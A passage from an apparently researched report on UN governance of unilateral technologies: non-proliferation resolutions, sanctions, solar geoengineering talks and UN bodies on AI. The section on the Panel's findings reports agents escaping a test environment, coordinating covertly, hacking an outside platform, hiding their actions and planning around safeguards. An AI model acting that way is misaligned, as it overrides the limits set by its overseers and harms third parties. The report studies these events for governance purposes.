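A non-state actor here means a person or organisation "not acting under the lawful authority of any State." A private company that has its government's permission may fall outside this definition. If the Council copied the wording into a rule on seabed mining, for example, a company with a US permit could argue that the rule did not cover it.

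States had six months to send a first report to the new 1540 Committee, which compares their laws with a long list of possible measures. More than twenty years later, 185 of the 193 UN members have reported, according to the 1540 Committee (2025). The committee carried out full reviews in 2009, 2016 and 2022, and the next is due in 2027. It also passes on states' requests for help and has received 33 from 24 states, according to a United Nations account from August 2025.

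Reporting is much more common than full implementation. For the 2022 review, the committee had recorded 61% of the possible measures on nuclear weapons, 58% on chemical weapons and 50% on biological weapons, according to the BWC ISU (2022), the support unit for the treaty against biological weapons. UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026) reports that only six of the eleven members of South-East Asia's regional association have national laws on export controls. These figures cover whether a law exists, not whether border guards enforce it. The committee has no penalties for a state that falls short.

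UN rules do reach some companies. UNODA says the logistics firm DHL, which works in more than 220 countries and territories, checks shipments, customers and suppliers against UN, US and European sanctions lists. The Council can also put a company on a sanctions list, which obliges governments to freeze its assets. But firms already have strong reasons to comply, since US sanctions can cut them off from the dollar, and it is hard to tell how much the UN rules add.

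Nobody knows how many attacks resolution 1540 has prevented. No terrorist group has used a nuclear weapon, but building one is extremely difficult for a private group, and none had succeeded before the Council adopted the resolution in 2004 either.

### Can fifteen states legislate for everyone?

The Security Council can make law for all 193 UN member states with nine votes, provided no permanent member vetoes it. India argued in 2004 that the Council was taking on a treaty-making power that the Charter had not given it. Pakistan, then a Council member, objected that an unrepresentative body should not legislate for the world, but eventually voted for the resolution.

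The legal dispute is over what counts as a "threat to the peace" under the UN Charter. Opponents of Council legislation think the phrase covers only a particular crisis, such as an invasion, and that general rules need a treaty and each state's consent. Supporters reply that the Charter sets no such limit. In its 2004 briefing on resolution 1540, Chatham House, a London research institute, explained that the Council could impose binding rules because it had found the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to be a threat in itself.

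Critics also object to the way the permanent members wrote the resolution. The United States circulated a draft among the five in December 2003, and they discussed it for months before the ten elected members or the public could take part, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Security Council Resolution 1540*. All five had nuclear weapons, and the text placed no new duty on them to disarm. The Council did hold an open debate shortly before the vote, and dozens of other states spoke. One delegate told the Council that states could trust the new committee because it would decide unanimously.

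Speed is the strongest argument on the other side. A treaty would have taken years to negotiate, and traders could have moved to countries that stayed out of it. One government with weak export laws could have undone the work of all the others, as in Bostrom and colleagues' argument about the most permissive country.

States have largely accepted both resolutions in practice. Almost all of them report on their laws, and in 2022 the Council extended the 1540 committee's mandate by ten years. This weakens the claim that the Council had no right to act, but it does not show that states would accept Council legislation on a more divisive subject. A similar law on AI would probably meet much more resistance, because many governments want their own companies to build advanced AI, while hardly any wanted terrorists to have nuclear weapons.

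### North Korea and the end of the expert panel

The Council imposed its first sanctions on North Korea in October 2006, days after the country's first nuclear test. By the end of 2017 it had banned North Korean exports of coal, iron, textiles and seafood and limited the country's imports of refined oil to 500,000 barrels a year. China and Russia voted for all of these measures. North Korea still carried out five more nuclear tests and developed missiles that can probably reach the United States.

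The sanctions made the weapons more expensive and may have slowed the programme, but nobody can say by how much. North Korea smuggled coal and oil by transferring cargo between ships at sea, and it stole large amounts of cryptocurrency. A panel of UN experts reported on these methods for years, which helped governments and banks identify the ships and companies involved.

Russia's interests changed after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, because it began to buy shells and missiles from North Korea. On 28 March 2024 it vetoed the renewal of the expert panel, which 13 members had supported, while China abstained. Russia argued that the sanctions no longer suited the situation and that the Council should review them every year. The panel closed a month later. Eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, then set up their own monitoring team. It can publish evidence, but it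 has no UN mandate, and Russia and China do not recognise its work.

The sanctions remain legally binding. Russia could not repeal them alone, since the United States or another permanent member would have vetoed the repeal, but it could stop UN investigators from documenting violations, including Russia's own.

### Iran and the return of UN sanctions

The sanctions on Iran included a way around the veto. In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to limit its nuclear programme, and the Council suspended its earlier sanctions in resolution 2231. If a party to the deal complained of serious violations, the old sanctions would return automatically unless the Council adopted a resolution within 30 days to continue the relief. Under this procedure, which diplomats called "snapback," a veto of that resolution would restore the sanctions.

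France, Germany and the United Kingdom started the process of restoring sanctions on Iran in August 2025. On 19 September the Council failed to adopt a resolution to continue the sanctions relief, as the United Nations' *Non-Proliferation* (2025) records. A week later China and Russia proposed a six-month delay, which the Council rejected by nine votes to four with two abstentions, according to Scoop's *UN Security Council Blocks China-Russia Resolution On Iran Sanctions* (2025). The sanctions returned on 27 September.

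China and Russia say that the three European states had no right to use the procedure and that all the sanctions ended on 18 October 2025, when resolution 2231 was due to expire. Iran agrees, and its mission formally objected to a new UN report on the resolution on 2 December 2026, according to *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.'s report on expired resolution 2231* in the Iranian newspaper Tehran Times. The British government says the sanctions bind every member. No court has ruled on the dispute.

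Snapback legally restored the sanctions on Iran, but not the cooperation they depend on. The sanctions committee works by consensus, so China and Russia could block its decisions. According to the *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) from Security Council Report, an independent group that follows the Council, in April 2026 they apparently opposed updates to the sanctions list and rejected the candidates for the expert panel, which never started work.

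The dispute also spread to other committees. Members choose the chairs of all the Council's committees and working groups as a package, and China and Russia would not accept a package that included a chair for the Iran committee. By July 2026 none of these bodies had a chair, the longest gap since records of these decisions began in 1979, according to Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). The Council's monthly president handled only their urgent tasks. The United States delivered the 1540 committee's annual briefing in March because the committee had no chair.

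China and Russia could not prevent the Council from discussing Iran. On 12 March 2026, Russia asked for a vote on the agenda and lost by 11 votes to 2, with two abstentions, because the veto does not apply to procedure. On 17 September, a proposal to extend the expert panel for another year received the same 11 votes in favour but failed because China and Russia vetoed it. The US delegate warned that without an independent panel of experts, "this council loses its principal source" of impartial reporting, according to AP's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* (2026).

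The record before 2025 is better. Sanctions gave other governments something to bargain with, and in 2015 Iran accepted nuclear limits and inspections in exchange for relief. But the US and European measures against Iran's oil and banks went well beyond the UN's and probably accounted for most of the pressure. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran later enriched uranium close to weapons grade. Since Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, inspectors have been unable to verify what happened to about 441 kilograms of that uranium.

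### Russia's veto on weapons in orbit

In 2024 Russia also blocked Council action on a weapon it might deploy itself, the nuclear anti-satellite weapon that the United States accuses it of developing. Russia denied that it planned to put one in space. A nuclear explosion in low orbit could disable large numbers of satellites from many countries, so such a weapon would fit the definition of a unilateral technology.

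The United States and Japan drafted a resolution that repeated the Outer Space Treaty's ban on placing weapons of mass destruction in orbit and called on states not to develop such weapons for that purpose. On 24 April 2024, thirteen members voted in favour, China abstained and Russia vetoed it. The text contained no sanctions or inspections, and the treaty's ban had bound Russia since 1967.

Russia's delegate called the resolution a trick because it singled out weapons that states had already banned and ignored all others. Russia and China had proposed an amendment to keep every kind of weapon out of space, but it did not get the nine votes it needed. There are good reasons to want a wider ban, although it would be harder to verify because a satellite that can repair another can also damage it. But Russia could have voted for both bans, so its support for the wider one was no reason to reject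 the narrower one.

### Which capable actors can the Council reach?

The Council can bind a private actor most easily when the host state also wants to stop that actor. It is least able to bind a permanent member or a company that a permanent member supports.

| Capable actor | Can the Council bind it? | Can it enforce the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Private actor whose host state opposes it | Yes, through the host state's law | Usually, if the host state has effective police and courts |
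| Private actor whose host state supports it | Only by binding the host state or other countries | As well as it can against the host state |
| State with no veto and no protector | Yes | Often, through sanctions and possibly force |
| State that a permanent member protects | Only while the protector agrees | Poorly once the protector changes its mind |
| Permanent member | No, unless it agrees | No |

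The Council's clearest success against a determined state was disarming Iraq. In 1991, after a coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, the Council ordered it to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear programmes. Inspectors destroyed large stocks, and after the 2003 invasion American investigators found no active programme. But Iraq had just lost a war, and no permanent member protected it at the time. The trade embargo on Iraq also caused great hardship for civilians, which made governments more reluctant to use such broad sanctions again.

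A permanent member may protect a state that is not a close ally. China and Russia supported sanctions on both North Korea and Iran for years, then changed course when their relations with the West worsened. A rule on a technology would have to last for decades, and a government planning to break it could wait for a similar shift in relations among the permanent members.

The Council could restrict the leading frontier AI companies only with the consent of the United States and China. But if the two governments already accepted a rule, they could use the Council to extend it to every other state. Resolution 1540 worked this way and was adopted less than five months after the first American draft. The permanent members would not be able to rely on an outside body to enforce the rule against each other, just as the Soviet Union and the United States could not in 1946.

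### What the Assembly can do when the Council is blocked

Since April 2022 the General Assembly has met to debate each veto within ten working days, unless it is already meeting in emergency session on the same subject. The permanent member that cast the veto does not have to attend, and the debate cannot overturn its vote. The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026) reports that at the meeting on Iran on 1 October 2026, Russia defended its position and the United States announced that it would seek an independent monitoring panel outside the Council. JNS's *Waltz blasts Russia, China for killing Iran snapback sanctions panel* notes that the US ambassador did not explain how the panel would work.

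The Assembly can also recommend sanctions. In May 1951, during the Korean War, it asked all states to stop sending arms, oil and other strategic goods to China and North Korea. Western governments largely did so, but the Soviet Union and its allies ignored the request. Voluntary sanctions work best when the countries that support them control something the target needs. A few countries dominate the supply of advanced AI chips, for example, while the aircraft and materials for solar geoengineering are easier to replace.

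Monitoring is a more promising role for the Assembly because it does not always require the target's cooperation. After Russia repeatedly vetoed action on Syria, the Assembly voted 105 to 15, with 52 abstentions, in December 2016 to create a body that would collect evidence of serious crimes there. Working from outside the country, the investigators gathered documents, videos and testimony and shared them with national prosecutors. But the Syrian government refused them entry, and they could not work inside the country until it fell in December 2024.

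## Why has solar geoengineering found no UN body to decide on it?

No UN body decides whether a state or company may deploy solar geoengineering. Switzerland has twice asked the UN Environment Assembly, but only for a study of the technology and ways to govern it. The Assembly includes all 193 UN members, meets every two years and oversees the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). Switzerland withdrew both proposals, in 2019 and 2024, because governments could not agree on who should do the study or what it was for.

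### What a state would need to cool the planet

The leading method is stratospheric aerosol injection. Aircraft would carry sulphur dioxide to about 20 kilometres, where it would form fine droplets that spread around the globe and reflect sunlight. The droplets fall out within a year or two, so the aircraft would have to keep flying for as long as anyone wanted the cooling. If the flights stopped abruptly, the warming they had offset would return quickly. Wake Smith estimated in 2020 that each degree of cooling would cost about $18 billion a year. Many governments could afford that, but they would first have to develop a new aircraft, because no existing one can carry heavy loads that high.

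The legal scholar Edward Parson thinks people overstate the risk that a small state would deploy solar geoengineering alone. It would have to keep its fleet flying for decades while larger powers threatened it with sanctions or force. If he is right, the states that could act alone are mostly major powers, and several of them hold a veto in the Security Council. A small state might still manage it under a major power's protection.

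### The Swiss proposal of 2019

In a draft of March 2019, Switzerland asked UNEP to assess the state of geoengineering technologies and the tools for governing them. The draft covered solar geoengineering together with carbon dioxide removal (ways of taking carbon dioxide out of the air). About a dozen countries supported it.

*Perspectives on the UNEA resolution* (Corry, Möller and colleagues) collects explanations of what happened next from nine researchers, some of whom had watched the talks. Ina Möller thinks Switzerland chose the Assembly because it was the safest place to raise a difficult subject. The Assembly had less power and fewer long-running disputes than the climate and biodiversity treaties, and the draft resolution neither endorsed nor condemned research.

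The United States and Saudi Arabia led the opposition to a UNEP assessment. They argued that any assessment belonged with the IPCC, the UN panel that reviews climate science, and that carbon removal should be handled separately from solar geoengineering. An IPCC report would have focused on how well the technologies counter climate change, while UNEP would also have examined governance and other environmental effects.

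Olaf Corry, who attended, doubts that the two governments were worried about the IPCC's work. They had declined to endorse its latest report, and only eight of the hundreds of points in the outline of its next report mentioned geoengineering technologies. Jesse Reynolds also criticises the US position, but considers it reasonable to leave the science to the IPCC and the governance to UNEP.

As concessions, supporters of the draft reduced the study to a compilation, deleted a line about the lack of international oversight, and named the IPCC as the primary forum for assessment. The opponents then put the entire text in square brackets, which the UN uses to mark disputed wording, and called it premature.

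Two people who were there give different accounts of the last day. Duncan McLaren writes that the opponents rejected every compromise. Matthias Honegger writes that the United States seemed ready to accept a much shorter Swiss text, which asked only for a report on how international organisations saw their own roles. That text left out the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should guard against serious harm before the science is certain, and the EU would not give up the principle. In Honegger's account, both sides cared more about how the technology was described than about the study.

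### A narrower proposal in 2024

Switzerland tried again at the February and March 2024 session, with a draft on solar geoengineering alone. It proposed an expert group under UNEP to report on the science, possible uses, ethics, risks and benefits. McLaren and Corry also watched these talks and described them in Legal Planet's *Countries failed to agree first steps on solar geoengineering at the UN*.

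The United States, supported by Saudi Arabia and Japan, again wanted the work done elsewhere. It now preferred a new project of the World Climate Research Programme, which is linked to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO). US negotiators also wanted "science first" and said it was premature to assess legal, social or security questions.

The biggest change from 2019 was the role of African states. In August 2023 their environment ministers called for a global mechanism to prevent the use of solar geoengineering, and the African Group wanted the resolution to acknowledge that call. Its members also wanted better access to information but feared that a UN study would make experiments look acceptable. Fiji, Vanuatu and Pakistan, all highly vulnerable to climate change, broadly agreed with the African Group. Mexico had a separate complaint because the American start-up Make Sunsets had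 released balloons of reflective particles from Mexican territory without permission.

Negotiators cut the text until it asked only for a paper on options for a repository of existing information, but they still could not agree. According to Legal Planet, the African states objected to a role for the WMO and to wording that seemed to approve new activities. The United States did not want to collect submissions from governments and other groups until neutral scientific information was available. It also found the introduction too cautious, while the African states, Mexico and others wanted more caution.

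Hassan, whose organisation DSG also observed the talks, describes a more constructive African Group, which itself proposed the repository and did not oppose adopting the resolution. She blames the failure on a lack of time and expertise, and on lobbying outside the room by people with strong views on both sides. The two accounts are compatible if the African states liked their own proposal but disliked the details that others added. Small delegations also could not attend all the negotiations, because the Assembly was working on about two dozen resolutions in parallel groups.

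Möller had partly blamed the Trump administration for the failure of the first attempt, but the Biden administration took nearly the same position on the second in 2024. Joshua Horton and Reynolds had criticised the Swiss for combining solar geoengineering with carbon removal in the first attempt. The second attempt failed even with carbon removal taken out of the text, which fits Horton's view that solar geoengineering was the harder of the two subjects.

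McLaren and Corry suggest in Legal Planet's *The global conversation about solar geoengineering just changed* that the United States wanted to keep its freedom of action. One delegate told them that the US government believed it had a technological lead. This explanation is plausible, but it is the observers' interpretation, and they saw no sign that any major power was planning to deploy solar geoengineering. China and Russia mostly kept quiet, though Russia helped the United States remove text that might have opened access to security assessments.

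### Would a vote have made a difference?

The Assembly's rules allow majority votes, but its members try to reach consensus, and sponsors usually withdraw a text that remains in dispute. A few determined states can therefore block a resolution without a vote that would show how little support they have.

The 2019 draft would probably have passed a vote, since McLaren reports that many countries supported it and only a vocal minority did not. UNEP could also have done the study without American or Saudi help, because it would have been reviewing published work.

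The position in 2024 was less clear because consensus hid a disagreement among the countries that wanted some kind of resolution. The United States wanted a purely scientific exercise, the African states wanted a warning against use, and Switzerland and the EU wanted something in between. A cautious text that acknowledged the African call might have won a majority, but it would have differed from the resolution Switzerland proposed.

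UNEP has studied solar geoengineering even though governments have not agreed on a mandate for the work. An expert panel it convened published a report in 2023, and UNEP issued a working paper in May 2026. Governments therefore have all or much of the information that Switzerland asked for in 2019, but the lack of a mandate makes it easier for a state to dismiss findings it dislikes.

### What has happened since 2024

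Nobody proposed a resolution on solar geoengineering at the Assembly's next session, in December 2025, according to *UNEA-7 and the Quiet Conversation on SRM* (Hassan and Thompson, 2025). People discussed it only in corridors and at side events. The session produced 11 resolutions and three decisions on other subjects (UN, 2025).

Conditions for a scientific assessment had also worsened. The United States was absent from many of the discussions, according to Dialogue Earth's *How the Global South tried to steer the recent UN Environment Assembly*. For the first time, governments failed to adopt the summary of UNEP's main report on the state of the environment. Governments that cannot agree on a summary covering familiar subjects such as pollution will find it hard to agree on one about solar geoengineering.

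The EU's member governments took a firmer position on 21 April 2026, when they called for a moratorium on deployment, according to *Développements récents en géo-ingénierie solaire* (Church, 2026), an article by a campaigner against geoengineering. UNEP's working paper, released on 12 May, found that solar geoengineering is not currently a viable response to climate change but recommended more research under global coordination. Church welcomed the finding but criticised the recommendation.

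The Assembly will not meet again until December 2027, according to Power Shift Africa's *UNEA7*. Even if it adopts a third proposal then, a study is unlikely to appear before 2028, nine years after the first attempt.

### What existing agreements cover

Three older agreements deal with parts of the problem. None of them would stop a determined state from cooling the planet for peaceful purposes.

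| Agreement | What it restricts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Decision under the Convention on Biological Diversity (2010) | Geoengineering that may affect biodiversity | Small controlled studies, and the United States, which is not a party |
| Amendment to the London Protocol (2013) | Adding material to the sea for geoengineering | Particles released into the stratosphere |
| Environmental Modification Convention, or ENMOD (1976) | Hostile use that causes widespread, long-lasting or severe damage | Peaceful use |

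The 2010 decision comes closest to a general rule. In it, the parties asked governments to ensure that no climate-related geoengineering that may affect biodiversity takes place until there is an adequate scientific basis for it and governments have considered the risks. People often call the decision a moratorium, but it is not legally binding. It also does not specify who decides whether the evidence is adequate, so a government that wanted to deploy could declare that it is.

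The parties to the biodiversity convention, which also works by consensus, reaffirmed the decision in 2024. According to ETC Group (2024), which campaigns against geoengineering, Saudi Arabia alone forced them to delete a proposed paragraph expressing concern about the growth of uncontrolled field experiments.

The London Protocol controls dumping at sea. A 2013 amendment would set binding rules on marine geoengineering, but so far it lists only one technique, adding nutrients to the ocean to make plankton grow. The parties have since considered adding others, including marine cloud brightening, in which ships spray sea salt to make clouds more reflective. Two-thirds of the parties must accept the amendment before it takes effect, and far fewer have done so.

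ENMOD is a binding treaty with nearly 80 parties, including China, Russia and the United States. Governments negotiated it after the United States seeded clouds during the Vietnam War to flood enemy supply routes. It prohibits using the environment as a weapon against another party, but expressly allows peaceful uses. If a state cooled the planet to protect its own harvests and caused a drought abroad, the victims would have to show that the use was hostile. They could complain to the Security Council, where the state responsible might have a veto.

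### Agreeing never to use it

Frank Biermann, Aarti Gupta and colleagues proposed an international non-use agreement in 2022. Governments that joined would make five commitments:

- to give no public money to developing the technology
- to ban outdoor experiments on their territory
- to grant no patents for it
- not to deploy it, even if someone else had developed it
- to oppose its adoption as a policy option in international bodies

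A group led by Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh that included Gupta restated the case against using solar geoengineering in November 2026, two days after the UN climate conference in Antalya ended without a main decision. They argue that only full deployment could show how the technology would affect rainfall and ecosystems, and by then people would already be living with the results. In their view, precaution requires states to give the technology up because no safe experiment could provide the evidence needed to justify using it. General research on the atmosphere and climate could continue, according to the University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026).

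Their strongest point is that a small test, such as a balloon flight, could show how particles clump together or react with ozone, but not how the monsoon would respond to decades of cooling. The conclusion that all outdoor work should stop is harder to defend, because a government facing an emergency may decide to deploy on poor evidence, and small experiments could at least rule out some of the worst materials. Many of the people whom Hassan and Thompson met in Nairobi wanted both strict limits on use and more knowledge.

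The main objection to a non-use agreement is that, like the treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, it would bind only the states that joined it. Supporters can reply that the timing is much better than it was for nuclear weapons, because no state is known to have built a fleet for solar geoengineering. The major powers accepted a ban on nuclear weapons in orbit when they had little to give up, and they might accept a non-use agreement for the same reason. However, the United States resisted even mild language about precaution in 2019 and 2024, which suggests otherwise.

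Verification could work reasonably well under an agreement. Satellites and balloons already measure particles in the stratosphere, and a programme large enough to cool the planet would be very hard to hide, though laboratory work and small flights would be much easier to conceal.

### Studying it first

Switzerland wanted to gather evidence before anyone decided. This approach commits governments to very little, and it could reduce the honest mistakes behind the unilateralist's curse. It also appeals to states without their own research programmes, which must otherwise rely on what richer countries publish.

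Opponents of geoengineering reply that research is not neutral, because it creates careers, equipment and institutions that depend on it continuing, and because a UN report can make the technology look like a normal option. The African Group's demands in 2024 followed from this concern.

Compromise made little progress in Nairobi, but McLaren and Corry think a deal might have been possible if the text had acknowledged the African call for non-use and allowed evidence from outside the natural sciences. Governments could also declare deployment off limits while research continued. This would have given the African states some protection against a slide from research to use, but would not have satisfied a US government that wanted to keep its options open.

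### Voting on how much to cool

Weitzman's three-quarters rule, by contrast, assumes that the world will have to choose an amount of cooling. Its logic takes only a few steps. Let *F* be the share of voters who think the current level is already enough or too much. Raising the level by one small step costs each of them λ and benefits everyone else by 1 − λ. The step reduces the total loss if

(1 − λ)(1 − F) > λF

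which simplifies to *F* < 1 − λ. With λ = 3/4, the world should go on raising the level as long as fewer than a quarter of voters object. A three-quarters vote tests exactly that, so counting votes gives the same answer as adding up everyone's losses. Nobody has to measure the losses, provided that voters know their own preferences and λ is right.

If votes were proportional to population, China and India would together hold about 35% of them. They could block any increase, and they could lower the level by themselves, since that needs only a quarter of the votes. The United States, which could probably build a fleet sooner than most countries, would hold about 4%.

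The main objection is that the nation most eager to cool has no reason to join. In the earlier five-nation example, the nation that wants 10 units gets them all by acting alone, but loses 2.25 under the rule. The other four together gain 24 from the rule, so they could compensate it and still come out ahead. But paying a nation not to deploy would give others a reason to threaten deployment too. Weitzman's voting body also cannot punish a nation that ignores the result.

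### Leaving it to a few capable states

A small group of states could avoid some of these difficulties. If Parson is right that only major powers could sustain a programme, an agreement among them would cover nearly every actor that matters. Without waiting for 193 governments to agree, they could share research plans, notify each other of experiments and promise to consult before deploying.

However, their interests would differ from everyone else's. Katharine Ricke, Juan Moreno-Cruz and Ken Caldeira showed in 2013 that a coalition strong enough to deploy has a reason to keep others out, because each new member may pull the level away from what the coalition wants. In the five-nation example, suppose only the nations that prefer 2, 3 and 10 units can deploy, and they decide by simple majority. They settle on 3. If they admit the nations that prefer 0 and 1, the result falls to 2, so the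 nation that prefers 3 would rather keep the group small.

Still, the group does much better than a free driver. With Weitzman's values, the total loss for all five nations is 6.25 at 3 units, compared with 25.5 at 10 units and 3.75 under his rule. A group of capable states might be a sensible first step if it were limited to restraint and information. It would have a much weaker claim to legitimacy if it decided to cool the planet on behalf of countries that had no vote. Lazard (2026) observes in *Planetary Power* that states and companies increasingly seem to want a strategic advantage from geoengineering, so even a promise of restraint might be hard to get.

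### Choosing a venue before agreeing on its purpose

Most of the dispute over whether to use the IPCC, the WMO or UNEP was about purpose. Governments that wanted to know whether the technology would cool the planet had good reason to prefer climate scientists, while those more concerned with who would control it and who would suffer from mistakes had good reason to prefer UNEP. Gupta noted after the 2019 session that people call a forum political or scientific depending on whether they like its conclusions. States will oppose a venue they expect to favour the other side, even if its task is modest.

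States do not always have to agree on a purpose before they negotiate. The cybercrime and tax negotiations began while governments still disagreed about whether a treaty was needed, because a majority could start them. When starting requires consensus, each side can refuse to begin until the mandate contains the outcome it wants. A sponsor of a third proposal in 2027 could try to agree on the purpose beforehand with the United States and the African Group, or ask the Assembly to vote.

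Dividing the work might make agreement easier. Climate scientists could report on physical effects while UNEP examined law, ethics and security, much as Reynolds suggested in 2019. The two reports would need to appear together, because the governments that care most about control would not trust a process in which the science came first and governance might never follow. The 2024 disagreement over "science first" was about this same concern, and dividing the work would not resolve it unless the United States accepted both parts at the start.

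## What have UN bodies done about frontier AI so far?

UN members have agreed to study AI through a UN body, something they twice failed to agree on for solar geoengineering. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a panel of scientists and a yearly conference on AI governance. The Security Council has held several meetings on AI, including one in September 2026 about the danger that people could lose control of it. Neither body has adopted binding rules for frontier AI, and the United States opposes any global system for regulating it.

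### How the Assembly set up the Panel and the Dialogue

The General Assembly's first resolutions on AI were general. It adopted a US text on safe and trustworthy AI in March 2024 and a Chinese text on helping developing countries that July, both without a vote. Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026) reports that 140 countries supported the Chinese text. In September 2024, governments agreed in the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology, to create a scientific panel on AI and a dialogue about governing it.

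States took another eleven months to settle the details. On 26 August 2025 they adopted resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), again without a vote. The Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries, said it had shown "considerable flexibility" but still demanded help in building AI capacity, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The EU had cared most about the scientists' independence.

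The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two can share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. Each year the Panel publishes a summary report and any shorter briefs it thinks necessary. Both must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive," so the Panel can explain what a policy would do but should not tell governments to adopt it.

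The Panel's job is to analyse existing research. The resolution gives it no right to test companies' models or demand their data, so it depends on what companies and outside researchers publish. Governments do not approve its reports line by line, as they do with the IPCC's summaries. This protects the scientists from political pressure but makes their findings easier to dismiss, because no government has accepted them.

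The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings together governments, companies, researchers and other groups for up to two days a year. The safety of AI systems is one of seven subjects on its agenda. The others include human rights, open-source software and the shortage of computing power in developing countries. The Assembly scheduled the first Dialogue for Geneva in July 2026, alongside an AI summit run by the UN's telecommunications agency, and the second for New York in 2027. The co-chairs, El Salvador and Estonia in the first year, write a summary that governments do not negotiate, so the Geneva meeting could not commit participants to anything.

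The second Dialogue's co-chairs have a more ambitious task. They must consult governments and try to reach "common understandings" on the priorities for international AI governance. Any such understandings will inform a review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly session that starts in September 2027. At that review, states may also decide whether to continue the Panel and the Dialogue.

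Both bodies deal only with non-military AI. This boundary is hard to draw for frontier AI, because the same model can help a programmer find a security flaw and an army exploit it. The Panel can study the model as a commercial product but not its use in war. Excluding military AI probably made consensus easier, because no government had to discuss its own armed forces.

Funding is also a weak point. The resolution directs the UN to support both bodies from existing resources and invites voluntary contributions, including from the private sector. Donors must make their contributions public, but an AI company could still help fund the Panel that assesses its products, and critics could then reasonably question the Panel's independence.

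### The American vote against the Panel

The consensus on the Panel lasted less than six months. Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 40 people from more than 2,600 candidates, after a review by three UN bodies. When the list reached the Assembly on 12 February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote. The Assembly appointed the 40 by 117 votes to 2, with two abstentions, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). The United States and Paraguay voted against, and 72 member states did not vote.

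AP reports that the US delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate and competence" and complained that the selection had not been transparent. She also said the United States would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and that it preferred to work with "like-minded nations."

The charge of overreach is weak because the Charter lets the Assembly set up subsidiary bodies and the Panel can only publish reports. The concern about how it works has more support. Britain voted for the appointments but asked the members to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those rules. Ukraine abstained because it believed the Russian expert had close links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank.

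US allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia. The Panel has two American and two Chinese members, so experts from both main host states take part despite the US government's opposition. However, both Americans are academics, and the people who know most about unreleased models work for the companies that build them.

Even the Panel's supporters wanted different things from it. The EU stressed scientific excellence and independence, while China asked the members to make capacity-building a "core issue." With 40 members and one main report a year, the Panel may struggle to give full attention to both the dangers of the most advanced models and the needs of countries with hardly any computing power.

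### The Panel's findings on AI agents

In September 2026 the Panel published a brief on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. It examined a July incident in which agents built by OpenAI escaped from an environment meant to test their hacking skills, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The Panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. People eventually stopped the attack, but the Panel does not take this as proof that they can reliably control such agents today. It was more worried about how companies train them. According to the Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*, the Panel found that current methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety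 instructions and hide what they have done. Safeguards may then fail once agents understand them well enough to plan around them.

Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the Panel, said the incident combined three conditions that researchers had long warned about: the agents had a misaligned goal, they were capable of pursuing it, and their environment let them.

A single incident can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it will happen. The test also encouraged the agents to hack, so they may behave differently in ordinary use. But the Panel did not regard the case as isolated. On 23 September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government website in June and accessed non-public files.

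The Panel issued a brief about two months after the attack, which is quick for a UN body. Its findings also bear on whether frontier AI is a unilateral technology. One of the models involved harmed another company although OpenAI had not released it. If testing alone can affect outsiders, rules that apply only when a company releases a model come too late to prevent such harm.

### Russia's draft and the vote of 79 to 57

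In November 2026 Russia introduced a draft resolution in the Second Committee with an uncontroversial title about supporting the work of the Panel and the Dialogue. Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea co-sponsored it. The draft has 13 points, including respect for human rights and a central role for the UN in discussions of AI, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). The draft does not cover military uses.

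The committee approved the draft on 24 November by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to the UN press release as reported in EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Russian media report 42 abstentions, which does not affect the result. Brazil, China, India and Mexico voted in favour. The EU, Japan, Norway, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States were among those against.

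Most of the stated objections were about procedure. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before states had discussed the substance. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. The United Kingdom said the vote showed the text lacked consensus.

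The procedural complaint matters because states may decide the future of both bodies at the 2027 review. A resolution passed a year earlier would give its supporters agreed wording to start from, and other states would have to argue for changing it. Russia replied that its draft created no duplicate processes. Mexico voted yes but called for respect for the existing mandates, so it seemed to share some of the EU's concern.

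States also disagreed about the draft's substance. It warns against letting a handful of companies and states monopolise AI, and calls for developing countries to have wider access to the technology. CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) reports that Russia's deputy representative, Dmitry Chumakov, said Western governments were hiding behind "tricks" to delay important decisions. The US delegate objected that the text favoured particular technologies and approaches. Both sides had interests at stake, since the leading companies are American and Russia has no comparable developer.

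Nearly all the Western states among the 57 had backed the Panel in February, so it would be a mistake to count the group as opponents of UN work on AI. The 79 were not simply supporters of Russia, because many developing countries have asked for access to AI for years. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the second Dialogue.

Russia's cybercrime resolution also received 79 votes in 2019 and was followed by a treaty negotiation, but this draft does not start one. The full Assembly is due to consider the draft in December 2026. The Assembly has the same members as the committee, so if everyone else voted as before, at least eleven supporters would have to switch to voting no to defeat it.

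### From the first Council debate to frontier AI

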